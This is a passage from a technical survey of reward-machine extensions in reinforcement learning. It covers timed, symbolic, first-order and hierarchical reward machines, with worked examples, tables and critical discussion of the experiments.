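In real time, a clock has infinitely many readings below M. One solution is to divide time into small steps, but the number of combined clock readings grows quickly as the steps shrink. For two clocks with M = 15, steps of one unit give 256 combinations of readings from 0 to 15, and steps of 0.2 give 5,776.

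*Regions* sort the readings into fewer groups. A clock that the machine compares only with 1 has four regions: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, and above 1. With two clocks, the region also depends on which clock will reach its next whole number first. Readings of x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 belong to the same region as x = 1.3 and y = 0.9, because y reaches 1 before x reaches 2 in both cases. Readings of x = 1.6 and y = 0.5 belong to a different region. All readings within a region satisfy the same guards now and can pass through the same sequence of regions later.

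The penalty for waiting depends on the exact delay, which a region doesn't specify. Majumdar and colleagues therefore add *corner points*, the whole-number clock readings at the edges of each region. As a decision moves earlier or later within a region, the discounted return changes in only one direction, so moving the decision towards one of the edges never makes the return worse. The learner stores a region together with one of its corners. It checks guards against the region and calculates penalties as if the clocks were at the corner.

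The taxi can so choose "just after 1" for clock x, which satisfies x > 1 without a penalty for waiting. A real taxi would do this with a very short delay. Majumdar and colleagues prove that policies learned this way can come as close as desired to the best real-time return, for episodes of limited length and a discount factor close enough to 1.

The policy must observe the environment state, the machine state and either the clock readings or the region and corner. The table gives the sizes of four learning problems in Taxi and Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid. "Visited" is the number of product states the agent encountered in training.

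| Task | Digital product | Visited | Real-time product | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, visit a green location on the way | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, different time limits | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, three goals in order | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, different time limits | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Real time enlarges the second product by a factor of 183, but the agent visited only about three times as many states. Most combinations of clock values can't occur, and Q-learning doesn't have to construct them in advance. Training took between 35 seconds and six minutes.

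#### Counterfactual delays

Delay actions give the agent much more to try. Majumdar and colleagues address this with counterfactual updates that vary the clock readings and the delay as well as the machine state. If the taxi drives at once and pays 50, the algorithm can calculate that waiting one unit first would have cost 40 in total, and update the value of waiting before the taxi has tried it.

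Updating everything would be slow. Even the small taxi machine has two non-terminal states, 48 combinations of readings and two useful delays, so each step would need 192 updates. The heuristic considers only readings close to the real ones and delays that satisfy some guard. In the experiments, it also kept only the 15 alternatives with the highest rewards.

This selection could make value estimates too high when actions have random outcomes. In Frozen Lake, where an action succeeds with probability 0.8, a configuration might make the top 15 when the move reaches a goal but not when it slips, so its estimated value would come mostly from successes. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers Q-learning without the heuristic.

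Majumdar and colleagues trained agents for up to 300,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. Agents trained with counterfactual updates earned significantly higher returns and finished episodes sooner, in both digital and real time. The updates in this test varied only clocks and delays, so the gain didn't come from counterfactual machine states.

#### What the clocks add

The corner-point method often earned more reward than digital clocks on tasks with substantial delays, most clearly in a Frozen Lake task that required precise timing. Majumdar and colleagues also tested an ordinary reward machine, but its agent missed the rewards for good timing only because it could not wait. With delay actions and an elapsed-time label, an ordinary machine could store digital clock readings in its states and describe the same tasks, although its diagram would be much larger.

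Another comparison kept the clocks and changed only the rewards. The taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach the green location within the next 15 and deliver the passenger within 15 more. The agent learned this reliably with a timed reward machine that gave rewards for each stage, but not with a monitor that gave a reward of 1 at the end of the task. As with SPECTRL, much of the practical benefit came from frequent rewards.

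The learning method also assumes that nothing in the environment changes while the agent waits, since the probability of the next state depends on the action but not on the delay. Counterfactual delays rely on this assumption, which fits a grid with holes but not the pedestrian signals and road traffic that Majumdar and colleagues use as motivation, since those change while a car waits. They suggest combining their machines with models in which the environment evolves in continuous time. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (2025) already uses such models, but its machines have no clock guards and so can't express a deadline directly.

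## Symbolic and first-order reward machines, whose guards are logical formulas

The guards of a task monitor can test a robot's position or fuel directly, but most other extensions still rely on labels, so someone has to program a detector for each event. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (March 2026), Krug and Neider remove the labelling function and write guards as formulas about the environment state, such as the agent's coordinates. First-order reward machines, which date from January 2025, keep the labels but let one guard refer to a group of objects, such as "all yellow checkpoints".

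### Guards over the raw state

A symbolic reward machine is a tuple ⟨𝓛, U, u₀, δ, ρ⟩, where 𝓛 is a logic, U is the set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial state. Each transition in δ has the form (u, φ, u′). The machine moves from u to u′ if the new environment state s′ satisfies the formula φ, and the reward is ρ(u, φ). The machine has no terminal states because the environment determines when an episode ends.

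Krug and Neider use linear real arithmetic, whose formulas combine linear inequalities such as x + 2y ≤ 7 with "and", "or" and "not". Other logics would also work, provided a program can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is valid. The machine has to meet two requirements:

- It is *deterministic*: if two transitions lead from the same machine state to different ones, no environment state satisfies both guards.
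- It is *complete*: in every machine state, every possible environment state satisfies at least one guard.

Labels make both properties easy to check, since an ordinary reward machine can list its labels one by one. With real-valued coordinates there are infinitely many inputs, so the check has to compare the formulas themselves. (The first requirement has a small gap. Two transitions to the *same* machine state may have overlapping guards and different rewards, which leaves the reward undefined where they overlap. The constraints in the learning algorithm rule this out.)

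The running example uses an office map of 15 × 11 cells. The robot must visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, and then return to its starting cell, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The guard for the left office is

5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6

On the grid, only cell (5, 5) satisfies it. In a continuous version of the map, where the robot can be at any real-valued position, the same guard covers a square with sides of length 1. The other two guards have the same form. The table assumes that the right office is at (9, 5) and the start at (2, 2), and it shows a run in which the robot passes through the right office too early:

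| Position | Formula that holds | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | not in the left office | u₀ | 0 |
| (5, 5) | in the left office | u₀ → u₁ | 1 |
| (7, 8) | not in the right office | u₁ | 0 |
| (9, 5) | in the right office | u₁ → u₂ | 2 |
| (2, 2) | at the start | u₂ → u₃ | 10 |

Completeness requires a self-loop on u₀ for all positions outside the left office, with guard x < 5 ∨ x ≥ 6 ∨ y < 5 ∨ y ≥ 6 and reward 0.

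### Q-learning with symbolic guards

QSRM, the learning algorithm for a known machine, is Q-learning for reward machines with one change. For each counterfactual update, it finds the next machine state and the reward by checking which guard s′ satisfies, instead of looking up a label.

QSRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning: bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state and action, and learning rates αₜ with Σαₜ = ∞ and Σαₜ² < ∞. The proof for ordinary reward machines carries over because whether a guard is true depends only on s′.

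Replacing each guard with a proposition, and adding a labelling function that tests that guard's formula, turns QSRM into Q-learning for reward machines. Krug and Neider ran both algorithms with the same random seeds and got identical learning curves, as expected. Symbolic guards therefore don't make learning faster when the machine is known. Their advantage is that they work with environments that return only a state and a reward, such as those in standard collections like Gymnasium.

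For continuous environments, one neural network per machine state replaces the tables, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies. The experiments covered the three-office task, a run between corners of the same map, and a version of Mountain Car in which an underpowered car must climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle and nearly stop, then climb the left-hand hill. Krug and Neider regularly paused training to run the current policy 20 times for up to 500 steps. QSRM reached the maximum score on both grid tasks, and the neural version did well on the continuous tasks but fell short of the maximum. Plain Q-learning, which has no memory, did badly. So did a deep Q-network that received the last 100 states, although these should have contained all the history it needed.

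### Whether Markovian rewards need labels

Krug and Neider argue that ordinary reward machines can't represent even Markovian rewards without a suitable labelling function. If a particular cell gives a reward, some label has to single out that cell.

This is true only of simple reward machines, which output numbers, and a footnote in the paper limits its discussion to them. General reward machines output whole reward functions, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that one machine state is enough for any Markovian reward. That state outputs the complete function r(s, a, s′) at every step without using labels. A general machine needs labels only to change state, so the argument for symbolic guards should rest on tasks that require memory.

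The general machine can represent some Markovian rewards that a symbolic reward machine can't. A symbolic reward machine has finitely many transitions, each with a single number as its reward, and its guards can't depend on the agent's action. It therefore can't represent the penalty in the cheetah task from the first section, which varies continuously with the forces the robot applies.

### Inferring the machine with LSRM

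LSRM, the algorithm for unknown machines, follows JIRP's loop but uses QSRM instead of Q-learning for reward machines. Its counterexamples contain environment states instead of labels, and its first hypothesis machine has one state and one self-loop. After each new search, it resets the Q-values.

#### When the user supplies the guards

In the first setting, LSRM-GF, the user provides a list of formulas that may serve as guards. The constraint problem has the same three kinds of variable as the one in Stochastic Reward Machine Inference, with formulas in place of labels: d(u, φ, u′) for transitions, x(e, t, u) for being in state u after step t of counterexample e, and o(u, φ) for rewards. There are four constraints:

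- If the machine uses two transitions from the same state, their guards must be incompatible.
- At each step of each counterexample, the machine is in exactly one state, and it starts in u₀.
- If x(e, t, u) and d(u, φ, u′) are true and the next environment state satisfies φ, then x(e, t+1, u′) is true and o(u, φ) equals the observed reward.
- Some transition applies at every step of every counterexample.

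The fourth constraint is needed because a machine whose guards never hold would otherwise trivially satisfy the third. The encoding for stochastic reward machines has no such constraint because every label there automatically has a transition. The solver may still leave parts of the map uncovered if no counterexample passes through them. After it finishes, LSRM therefore gives each machine state a self-loop with a reward of 0 for all inputs that satisfy none of the state's guards.

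The formulas are known in advance, so LSRM-GF can check which pairs are incompatible before it calls the solver. Otherwise the constraint would need a quantifier over all environment states to require that none satisfies both guards, which would slow the solver down severely.

#### When the user supplies only a template

In the second setting, LSRM-FT, the user gives the general form of the guards, and the solver fills in the constants. Krug and Neider use a box, which is one interval for each variable of the environment state, or the negation of a box. On the office map, a template is

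a ≤ x < b ∧ c ≤ y < d

with a, b, c and d unknown. The user also chooses how many such formulas each machine state may have.

Suppose the robot receives 0 at (4.2, 5.1) and 1 at (5.3, 5.8). A box that explains the reward of 1 must satisfy a ≤ 5.3 < b and c ≤ 5.8 < d, and exclude the first position. The positions are known numbers, so these conditions are still linear inequalities in the unknown constants. The box 5 ≤ x < 6, 5 ≤ y < 6 meets them, but so does the larger box 4.3 ≤ x < 14, 0 ≤ y < 11. The learner needs later counterexamples to shrink the second box.

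The solver can't check compatibility in advance because the boxes don't exist yet, so LSRM-FT makes the guards incompatible by construction. Each guard requires its own box to hold and all other boxes of the same machine state to fail. For example, the position x = 2.5 lies in both of the intervals 0 ≤ x < 3 and 2 ≤ x < 5, so it satisfies neither guard. If no counterexample visits the overlap, the added self-loop covers it with a reward of 0. The only remaining condition is that no guard may lead to two different machine states.

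Krug and Neider report no solving times, so their results don't show how far the method scales, but the size of the problem gives some indication. With three machine states and two boxes each, a 500-step counterexample produces 9,000 copies of the third constraint, and the solver has to choose 24 box edges. Further counterexamples add more constraints, and the solver has to prove that one and two machine states are not enough before accepting three.

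#### Exact rewards

LSRM accepts a hypothesis machine only if its rewards equal the observed ones, so, like JIRP, it assumes noiseless rewards. One could relax the equation for o(u, φ) in the third constraint by using the tolerance ε that Corazza and colleagues introduced for labelled machines. LSRM-FT could then explain a discrepancy by moving a box, changing a reward or adding a state, so it would probably need more data to find the right explanation.

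### What LSRM learned

Both versions of LSRM reached the maximum score on the grid tasks and good but lower scores in the continuous environments. The machines inferred for the three-office task show what LSRM can recover more clearly than these scores do.

With given guards, LSRM found machines with one state fewer than the original, because the transition with the reward of 10 led back to an existing state instead of to a separate final state. The episode ends at that point, so the difference cannot appear in any trajectory. With templates on the grid, some constants differed from the originals, but the boxes contained the same cells.

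On the continuous map, the learned box for the left office extended from about 4.99995 to 6.00046 in x and from 5.00201 to 6.0000005 in y. The true box extends from 5 to 6 in both directions. The two disagree only in thin strips along the edges, with a total area of about 0.0025. An agent whose positions were spread evenly over the map would enter these strips about once in 65,000 steps. (The paper's formula for the region joins the conditions on x and y with "and", which would leave only the corners.)

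These remaining errors hardly affect the best policy, but each one the agent encounters triggers another search and resets the Q-values. The convergence theorems don't establish whether these searches and resets eventually stop mattering. Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to a machine that almost surely gives the right rewards, provided the guards or templates can express the true guards and the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often. In a continuous environment with random movement or a random start, every particular sequence has probability zero, so the second condition can't hold. The corollary about optimal policies covers only finite environments.

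### How much labelling work remains

A designer who supplies the guards does nearly the same work as one who writes a labelling function. The formula 5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6 is the same test that a labelling function for the left office would perform, but it is written in the machine or the list of candidate guards instead of the environment's code. This makes existing environments easier to use and shows the reader what counts as reaching the office. A short label such as "left office" is easier to read, though, especially when a guard combines several boxes.

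Templates remove more of the work because the designer doesn't need to know where the offices are, but the designer still has to know the shape of the relevant regions and how many of them matter in each machine state. The offices in the experiments are boxes, which match the template exactly. A finite number of boxes could only approximate a round target or a diagonal boundary.

The environment state must also consist of meaningful quantities. An 84 × 84 greyscale image has 7,056 variables, so a single box would have 14,112 bounds, two per pixel. "The cup contains coffee" also doesn't correspond to a fixed range of brightness for each pixel. A detector that turns the image into coordinates or object properties would solve this problem, but it would itself be a labelling function.

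The rewards in the three-office task also help the learner. Each office gives its own amount of reward as soon as the robot arrives, so the rewards show when and where every relevant event happens. With a single reward at the end, LSRM would have to infer where the first two offices are by comparing successful and failed runs.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay infer the machine without templates or rewards. They assume the learner can observe the policy of an agent that already performs the task well. If this agent behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, the histories must have led to different machine states. A SAT solver then searches for labels and transitions under which the two histories in every such pair lead to different states.

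This removes the detectors, but the environment must be finite, and the learner must know its transition probabilities and an upper bound u on the number of machine states. Shehab and co-workers prove that histories of up to |S| · u² steps are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states. With 108 cells and a bound of four machine states, this is 1,728 steps. The labels are numbers attached to individual cells, so a person has to work out what they mean, whereas a box at least shows which region matters.

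### Machines that read the whole trajectory

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) had earlier used the name "symbolic reward machine" in a different sense, for machines whose guards and rewards are functions of all states and actions since the start of the episode. A guard can therefore count events or look up what happened earlier.

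Krug and Neider object that this makes the automaton unnecessary in theory, because a single function of the trajectory could compute every reward. It also makes the product process unmanageable, since each of its states contains a complete trajectory. Zhou and Li avoid learning values for these states by training a neural-network policy that receives input only from the environment, and they use the machine only to provide more helpful rewards.

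#### A machine with holes

In the KeyCorridor task, the agent has to find a key hidden in one of several rooms, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a ball. The environment rewards only the final step. A designer might add a reward for opening doors to encourage exploration, but then the agent could earn more by opening and closing the same door forever.

Zhou and Li prevent this with a counter in the guard. Let n be the number of doors the agent has opened before finding the key, and let k, o and c be the rewards for picking up the key, opening a door and closing one. The machine rewards a door opening only if

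n(c − o) + k > 0

With k = 1, o = 0.1 and c = −0.1, the condition becomes 1 − 0.2n > 0, so the agent receives a reward for only the first four openings. When the agent finds the key, the machine subtracts the rewards it has already given for opening doors, so after four rewarded openings the agent receives 0.6 for the key instead of 1.

The user specifies the machine, including its states, guards and counters, but leaves the reward values as *holes*. The user can constrain these values, for example by requiring that closing a door not earn a positive reward, or that the key be worth at least as much as the difference between the rewards for opening and closing a door. The machine for KeyCorridor has eight holes.

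#### Filling the holes from demonstrations

The method infers the values from a few trajectories recorded by an expert. Suitable values should give the expert at least as much reward on average as any other policy. The obvious approach would be to adjust the holes by gradient descent until the machine can tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. But its output can jump when a guard changes from false to true, so it has no usable gradient, and it scores whole trajectories instead of single steps. Zhou and Li therefore add a neural reward function f as an intermediary and repeat these steps:

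1. Train the agent's policy π with the rewards of the machine under the currently most likely hole values.
2. Train f to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. It classifies a step as the expert's with probability exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)). An additional term keeps f close to the machine's rewards.
3. Draw several sets of hole values from a normal distribution, whose mean and variance come from another neural network. Adjust that network so that the machine's rewards come closer to f, with a penalty if the mean violates the user's constraints.

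The approach is "hierarchical" because the hole values only indirectly affect how a trajectory is classified. They determine the machine's rewards, f acts as a noisy version of these rewards, and f determines the classification of whose trajectory it is.

#### Results with ten demonstrations

Zhou and Li tested the method on three grid tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, using ten demonstrations for each. Agents trained with the inferred rewards performed better and needed fewer steps than agents trained with the environment's own reward. Two standard methods that learn a neural reward function from demonstrations, without a reward machine, received almost no reward.

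A single demonstration was also enough to reach an average return of 0.8 in two of the tasks and 0.7 in the third. Few demonstrations are needed because the user has already supplied most of the solution, and only 5 to 12 numbers are missing. Those numbers still matter, since agents in a larger KeyCorridor learned nothing when the numbers were random values that satisfied all the constraints. On the two harder tasks, the method failed when Zhou and Li removed the constraints, but it worked about as well when they kept only those on the sign of each reward.

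The filled machines also transferred to larger maps. Rewards inferred in an 8 × 8 grid helped agents learn in a 16 × 16 grid, and rewards from a maze with two rooms helped in one with nine. The exception was the most elaborate machine, which changed the rewards for earlier steps in the stored training data when the agent unlocked a door. It did best in the small maze but worse than two simpler versions in the large one, perhaps because its rewards became too rare there.

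That machine has only three states, so its diagram looks as simple as the one for coffee delivery. But most of its behaviour is in the counters and the code attached to its transitions, so the number of states is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand.

### Guards that refer to groups of objects

Propositions are also limited because each one refers to a single event, as Ardon, Parac and colleagues point out in *FORM* (2025). If a task involves all objects of one colour, an ordinary reward machine has to name every object and represent every order in which the agent may reach them.

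A first-order reward machine uses labels with internal structure. When the agent steps on checkpoint 4, which is blue, the label contains blue(4). Guards can refer to individual objects, or they can use the quantifiers of first-order logic:

- ∃X. blue(X) is true if the agent is at *any* blue checkpoint now.
- ∀X. yellow(X) is true once the agent has visited *all* yellow checkpoints since the machine entered its current state.

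The agent can't stand on several checkpoints at once, so evaluating the second guard requires memory. The machine keeps a buffer of all labels since its last state change and empties the buffer at the next state change. The configuration, in the sense used for the other extensions, is the machine state together with this buffer.

The running example has two yellow checkpoints, 0 and 1, and two blue ones, 4 and 5. The agent must visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal:

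| Label | Machine state | Yellow checkpoints in the buffer afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {yellow(1)} | u₀ | 1 | 0 |
| {blue(4)} | u₀ | 1 | 0 |
| {yellow(0)} | u₀ → u₁ | none (emptied) | 0 |
| {blue(5)} | u₁ → u₂ | none (emptied) | 0 |
| {goal} | u₂ → t | none (emptied) | 1 |

The visit to checkpoint 4 comes too early and has no effect. An ordinary reward machine for this task has five non-terminal states, because it needs separate ones for "only 0 visited" and "only 1 visited". With n yellow checkpoints, the ordinary machine needs 2ⁿ + 1 non-terminal states (65 for six checkpoints and 1,025 for ten), while the first-order machine always has three.

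The quantifier shortens the description but doesn't reduce the information the policy needs, because the best next move depends on which yellow checkpoints remain. Ardon and colleagues therefore extend the policy's input with one indicator per checkpoint, set to 1 if the buffer contains that checkpoint. With six checkpoints, there are 63 combinations in u₀, since the machine leaves that state as soon as all six are complete. Adding u₁ and u₂ gives 65 configurations, as many as the ordinary machine has states. A neural network may still learn more easily from the indicators than from 65 unrelated state numbers, because visiting one checkpoint changes only one indicator.

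First-order guards also need a labelling function that identifies each object and reports its properties, whereas a symbolic reward machine in Krug and Neider's sense needs no labelling function. If a first-order guard depends on a numerical condition, such as x lying between 2 and 3, the designer must choose that interval in advance and turn it into a predicate.

### Learning first-order machines

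Ardon and colleagues infer the machine with ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. The agent starts by acting at random. After it first completes the task, ILASP searches for the machine with the fewest rules in which all successful traces, and no others, end in the accepting state. As in JIRP, a trace that the current machine misclassifies is a counterexample that triggers a new search. Because the machine must fit every trace, this method can't tolerate wrong labels, whereas Prob-IRM from Parac and colleagues can.

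The learner collects the objects and colours from the traces instead of knowing them in advance, so "all yellow checkpoints" means all those the agent has seen so far. In a task that requires visiting every yellow checkpoint, the first successful trace contains the complete set.

ILASP finds a machine by choosing from a list of candidate rules. For ordinary machines, the list contains (|U| − 2)(|U| − 1) · k · 2|P| rules, where |U| is the number of states, including one accepting and one rejecting state, k is the largest number of alternative guards between two states, and |P| is the number of propositions. With 14 propositions, the ordinary machine for the running example has |U| = 7 and k = 2, which gives 1,680 rules. The first-order version has |U| = 5 and k = 1, which gives 624 rules, even though each of six colours adds four possible conditions to every transition, since each quantifier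 can appear with or without a negation.

The experiments compared the two kinds of machine on three tasks in a grid with coloured checkpoints. The times are for the last search, the one that found the correct machine:

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
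| any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | no result within 1 hour | 12.8 s |

In the second task, both machines have the same number of states, and the first-order guards save almost no time. These guards help much more with "all", which multiplies states, than with "any", which only adds alternatives to a transition.

In the third task, the ordinary machine has just two more states and twice as many edges, yet search time rose from 12.8 seconds to more than an hour. The increase reflects the limits of exact search as much as those of ordinary reward machines. Ardon and colleagues didn't compare their method with heuristic learners, such as the state-merging method from Xu and colleagues' experiments.

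### One agent for each machine state

Most algorithms for reward machines use counterfactual updates, which require a method that can learn from experience generated by other policies. Ardon and colleagues instead train a separate agent for each machine state with Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns only from the agent's own recent actions. They describe this as a multi-agent problem, although only one agent acts at a time, and control passes to the next agent when the machine changes state.

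All agents whose machine states the run has visited share the reward equally, so if there are two, each receives 0.5 for completing the task. The agents depend on one another only through this final reward, which makes it easier to reuse one of them elsewhere. In Q-learning for reward machines, by contrast, the values in one machine state depend directly on those in the next, so changing one policy affects the updates of the others. Since the final reward depends on the whole run, an agent also has some reason to leave its successor in a good position, unlike the sub-policies in the hierarchical method for reward machines.

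In the first task, agents with the inferred first-order machine learned almost as fast as agents that had the machine from the start, and much faster than agents that had to infer an ordinary one. A policy without memory failed, and a recurrent network quickly reached a high return but never found the optimal policy. In the third task, agents with the inferred machine again reached the same final performance as those with the handcrafted one. All methods with a machine received shaping rewards for progress through its states, so memory alone doesn't explain their lead over the two networks.

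### Transfer from two checkpoints to six

A first-order machine remains correct when the number of objects changes. Ardon and colleagues reused the machine and policies trained with two checkpoints on the task "all yellow checkpoints, then the goal" for versions with four and six. An ordinary machine would need 4 non-terminal states for two checkpoints, 16 for four and 64 for six, while the first-order machine needs two in every case.

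| What they reused | Four checkpoints | Six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| machine and policies, retraining only the agent that visits the checkpoints | much faster than starting from scratch | much faster than starting from scratch |
| machine and policies, retraining both agents | clearly faster | slightly faster |
| machine and a single policy for all machine states | failed | failed |

These results are learning curves, without figures for the time saved. The first row requires someone to know which policy is still valid. That is easy to see in this task, because the way to the goal doesn't depend on how many checkpoints came before. The agent that visits the checkpoints has a new problem, because the number of possible combinations in its buffer rises from 3 to 15 or 63. The last row shows that a reusable machine isn't enough to make the policy reusable. The single policy had the same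 machine, but it lost what it had learned about reaching the goal while it adapted to the additional checkpoints.

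## Hierarchies of reward machines, which call one another

First-order guards shorten a machine when a task treats many objects alike. A task can also contain the same sequence of steps in several places, and an ordinary reward machine then needs a separate copy of those states for each place. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let one reward machine call another, so each subtask needs only one description. (They abbreviate the name to HRM, which Levina and colleagues use for the older hierarchical learning method for single reward machines.)

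### The definition, and the task BOOK traced by hand

A hierarchy ⟨ℳ, M_r, P⟩ consists of a set ℳ of reward machines, a *root machine* M_r that represents the whole task, and a set P of propositions that all the machines share. Each machine has an initial state and an accepting state, which it enters when its task is complete. It may also have a rejecting state for failures, such as stepping into lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the root machine accepts and 0 at every other step.

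The transition function φ maps two states and a machine to a formula. The formula φ(u, u′, M) must hold for the current machine to move from u to u′ by calling M, and is called the *context* of the call. Every transition is a call. A transition that only reads an event calls the *leaf machine*, whose single state is accepting, so it returns control immediately.

The running example is the task BOOK in Craft-world, a grid where the agent makes objects by visiting marked cells in the right order. To make PAPER, it must observe an event p and then an event w. LEATHER requires l and then w. BOOK requires PAPER and LEATHER, in either order, and then a final event t. The root machine has five states and five transitions:

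- From b₀ to b₁, it calls PAPER with the context ¬l.
- From b₀ to b₂, it calls LEATHER.
- From b₁ to b₃, it calls LEATHER.
- From b₂ to b₃, it calls PAPER.
- From b₃ to the accepting state b₄, it reads t.

The context ¬l keeps the hierarchy deterministic. Without it, the label {p, l} could start both PAPER and LEATHER.

Before starting a call, the hierarchy checks an *exit condition*, which combines the call's context with the condition for the called machine's first move. If that first move is another call, the exit condition also includes the contexts further down, as far as the leaf machine. In b₀, for example, the empty label satisfies the context ¬l, but PAPER should not start until the agent observes p. The exit condition for b₀ is (p ∧ ¬l) ∨ l.

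Like a recursive Markov decision process, the hierarchy keeps a *call stack*. Each entry holds a call and the state to which the calling machine will move when the called machine accepts. The configuration consists of the active machine, its current state and the call stack. (The formal definition also includes the context accumulated during nested calls, but this is always trivially true between steps.)

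| Label | What happens | Active machine and state | Call stack afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | BOOK calls PAPER | PAPER, halfway | PAPER, return to b₁ | 0 |
| {w} | PAPER accepts | BOOK, b₁ | empty | 0 |
| {} | nothing | BOOK, b₁ | empty | 0 |
| {l} | BOOK calls LEATHER | LEATHER, halfway | LEATHER, return to b₃ | 0 |
| {w} | LEATHER accepts | BOOK, b₃ | empty | 0 |
| {t} | BOOK accepts | BOOK, b₄ | empty | 1 |

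The agent can complete the two subtasks in either order, but it must finish one before it starts the other. If it observes p, then l, then w, it has completed only PAPER, because l has no effect while PAPER is active. The agent must then observe l again to complete the other subtask.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that the whole task fails if any machine in the hierarchy enters its rejecting state, that accepting and rejecting states have no outgoing transitions, and that the root machine's rewards match those of the environment. They also assume that no machine calls itself, directly or through other machines. This limits the height of the call stack, so these hierarchies can't express every task that a pushdown reward machine can, as Varricchione and colleagues point out. It also gives each machine a *height*, the largest number of nested calls it needs to reach the leaf machine.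 PAPER and LEATHER have height 1, and BOOK has height 2.

### Flattening a hierarchy

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, which accepts and rejects the same traces. Their algorithm starts with the lowest calls and works upwards. It replaces each call from u to u′ with a copy of the called machine, using u as the copy's initial state and u′ as its accepting state, and adds the context of the call to the copy's first transitions. If the called machine can return to its initial state, the algorithm first duplicates that state, because the context applies only when the call starts. The name of each copied state records which call it belongs to, so the flat machine stores in its states the information that the hierarchy keeps on the stack.

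In BOOK, each of the four calls to PAPER or LEATHER adds one halfway state, so the root machine's five states become nine. Two of the nine can merge because the agent needs w and then t from both, so the smallest flat machine has eight states. For BOOK alone, the hierarchy is larger, with eleven states across its three machines, not counting the leaf.

The hierarchy becomes much smaller when calls repeat at several levels. Suppose M₁ reads an event a and then an event b. M₂ calls M₁ twice, M₃ calls M₂ twice, and so on, with three states in each machine. Every additional level doubles the number of transitions in the flat machine but adds only two to the hierarchy:

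| Height of the root | States in the hierarchy | Transitions in the hierarchy | States in the flat machine | Transitions in the flat machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 32 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 1,025 | 1,024 |

The flat machine for ten levels is a chain of 1,024 transitions that reads a and b alternately. No smaller ordinary machine would work, because each state in the chain has a different number of events left to read.

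The proof contains a general formula for this growth. Suppose every machine of height i has Uᵢ states and makes Eᵢ calls from each state except the accepting one, all to machines one level below. The number of states in its flat version is then

Ūᵢ = Uᵢ + (Ūᵢ₋₁ − 2)(Uᵢ − 1)Eᵢ, starting from Ū₁ = U₁

Each of the (Uᵢ − 1)Eᵢ calls adds a copy of the flattened machine from the level below, without its initial and accepting states. With Uᵢ = 3 and Eᵢ = 1 at every level, the resulting flat machine has 2ⁱ + 1 states.

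A hierarchy saves space only if it reuses machines, that is, if the machines at one height make more calls than there are machines at the height below. If each of ten machines had two states and made a single call, the hierarchy would have 20 states and the flat machine only two.

Reuse does not solve the problem of unordered tasks from the first section. With ten subtasks in any order, the root machine still needs 1,024 states, one for each subset of completed subtasks. A designer could arrange the subtasks in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, using nine machines with four states each. But the agent would have to finish each group before leaving it, so the hierarchy would accept only 2⁹ = 512 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

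### Why a small hierarchy can still have many configurations

The number of configurations grows in the same way as the size of the flat machine. In the ten-machine example, M₁ is halfway through its task after one event and again after three. The agent has 1,023 events left in the first case and 1,021 in the second, but only the call stack distinguishes them, by recording whether M₂ is in its first or second call to M₁.

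A machine at height i can be halfway through its task with 2^(10−i) different call stacks. Adding these up over all ten heights, plus the initial configuration, gives 1,024 non-terminal configurations, which is also the number of non-terminal states in the flat machine. Q-learning for reward machines would therefore need 1,024 updates per environment step if it ran on the hierarchy's configurations, as it would with the flat machine. In the office grid with 108 cells and four actions, its table would have 442,368 values.

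The hierarchy can reduce this work only if the agent reuses what it has learned across calls. The agent has to reach a in 512 configurations, and one policy for reaching a can work in all of them. With a second policy for reaching b, the agent needs 864 values in total. Neither policy depends on the call stack, which the hierarchy uses only to decide what the agent must do next.

### Options for events and calls

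The learning algorithm uses *options*, a standard tool in hierarchical reinforcement learning. An option is a policy with a set of states in which it may start and a condition for stopping. A higher-level policy can choose an option as if it were a single, long action. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use two types:

- A *formula option* corresponds to a transition that reads an event. It chooses ordinary actions until the label satisfies the transition's formula, such as p ∧ ¬l.
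- A *call option* corresponds to a call to another machine, such as PAPER. It chooses further options until that machine accepts.

For each formula ψ, the algorithm trains a deep Q-network with the usual Q-learning target. The reward is 1 if the new label satisfies ψ and 0 otherwise, and the target omits future rewards if the label satisfies ψ or the agent has reached a dead end.

All formula options learn from one shared memory of environment steps, so a step taken while trying to reach p also provides information about how to reach l. This resembles the counterfactual updates in Q-learning for reward machines, with formulas in place of machine states. To save time, the algorithm updates only four networks after each step, giving priority to those updated least recently.

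BOOK has six formula options but needs only four networks. PAPER and LEATHER both use the network for w. If no cell produces p and l together, p ∧ ¬l is equivalent to p, so these two formulas can also share a network.

Call options need values for choosing among the transitions of a machine. Each machine has one network for this purpose, whichever machine called it. If an option takes k steps and leads to machine state u′ and environment state s′, the target for its value is

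r + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, next option)

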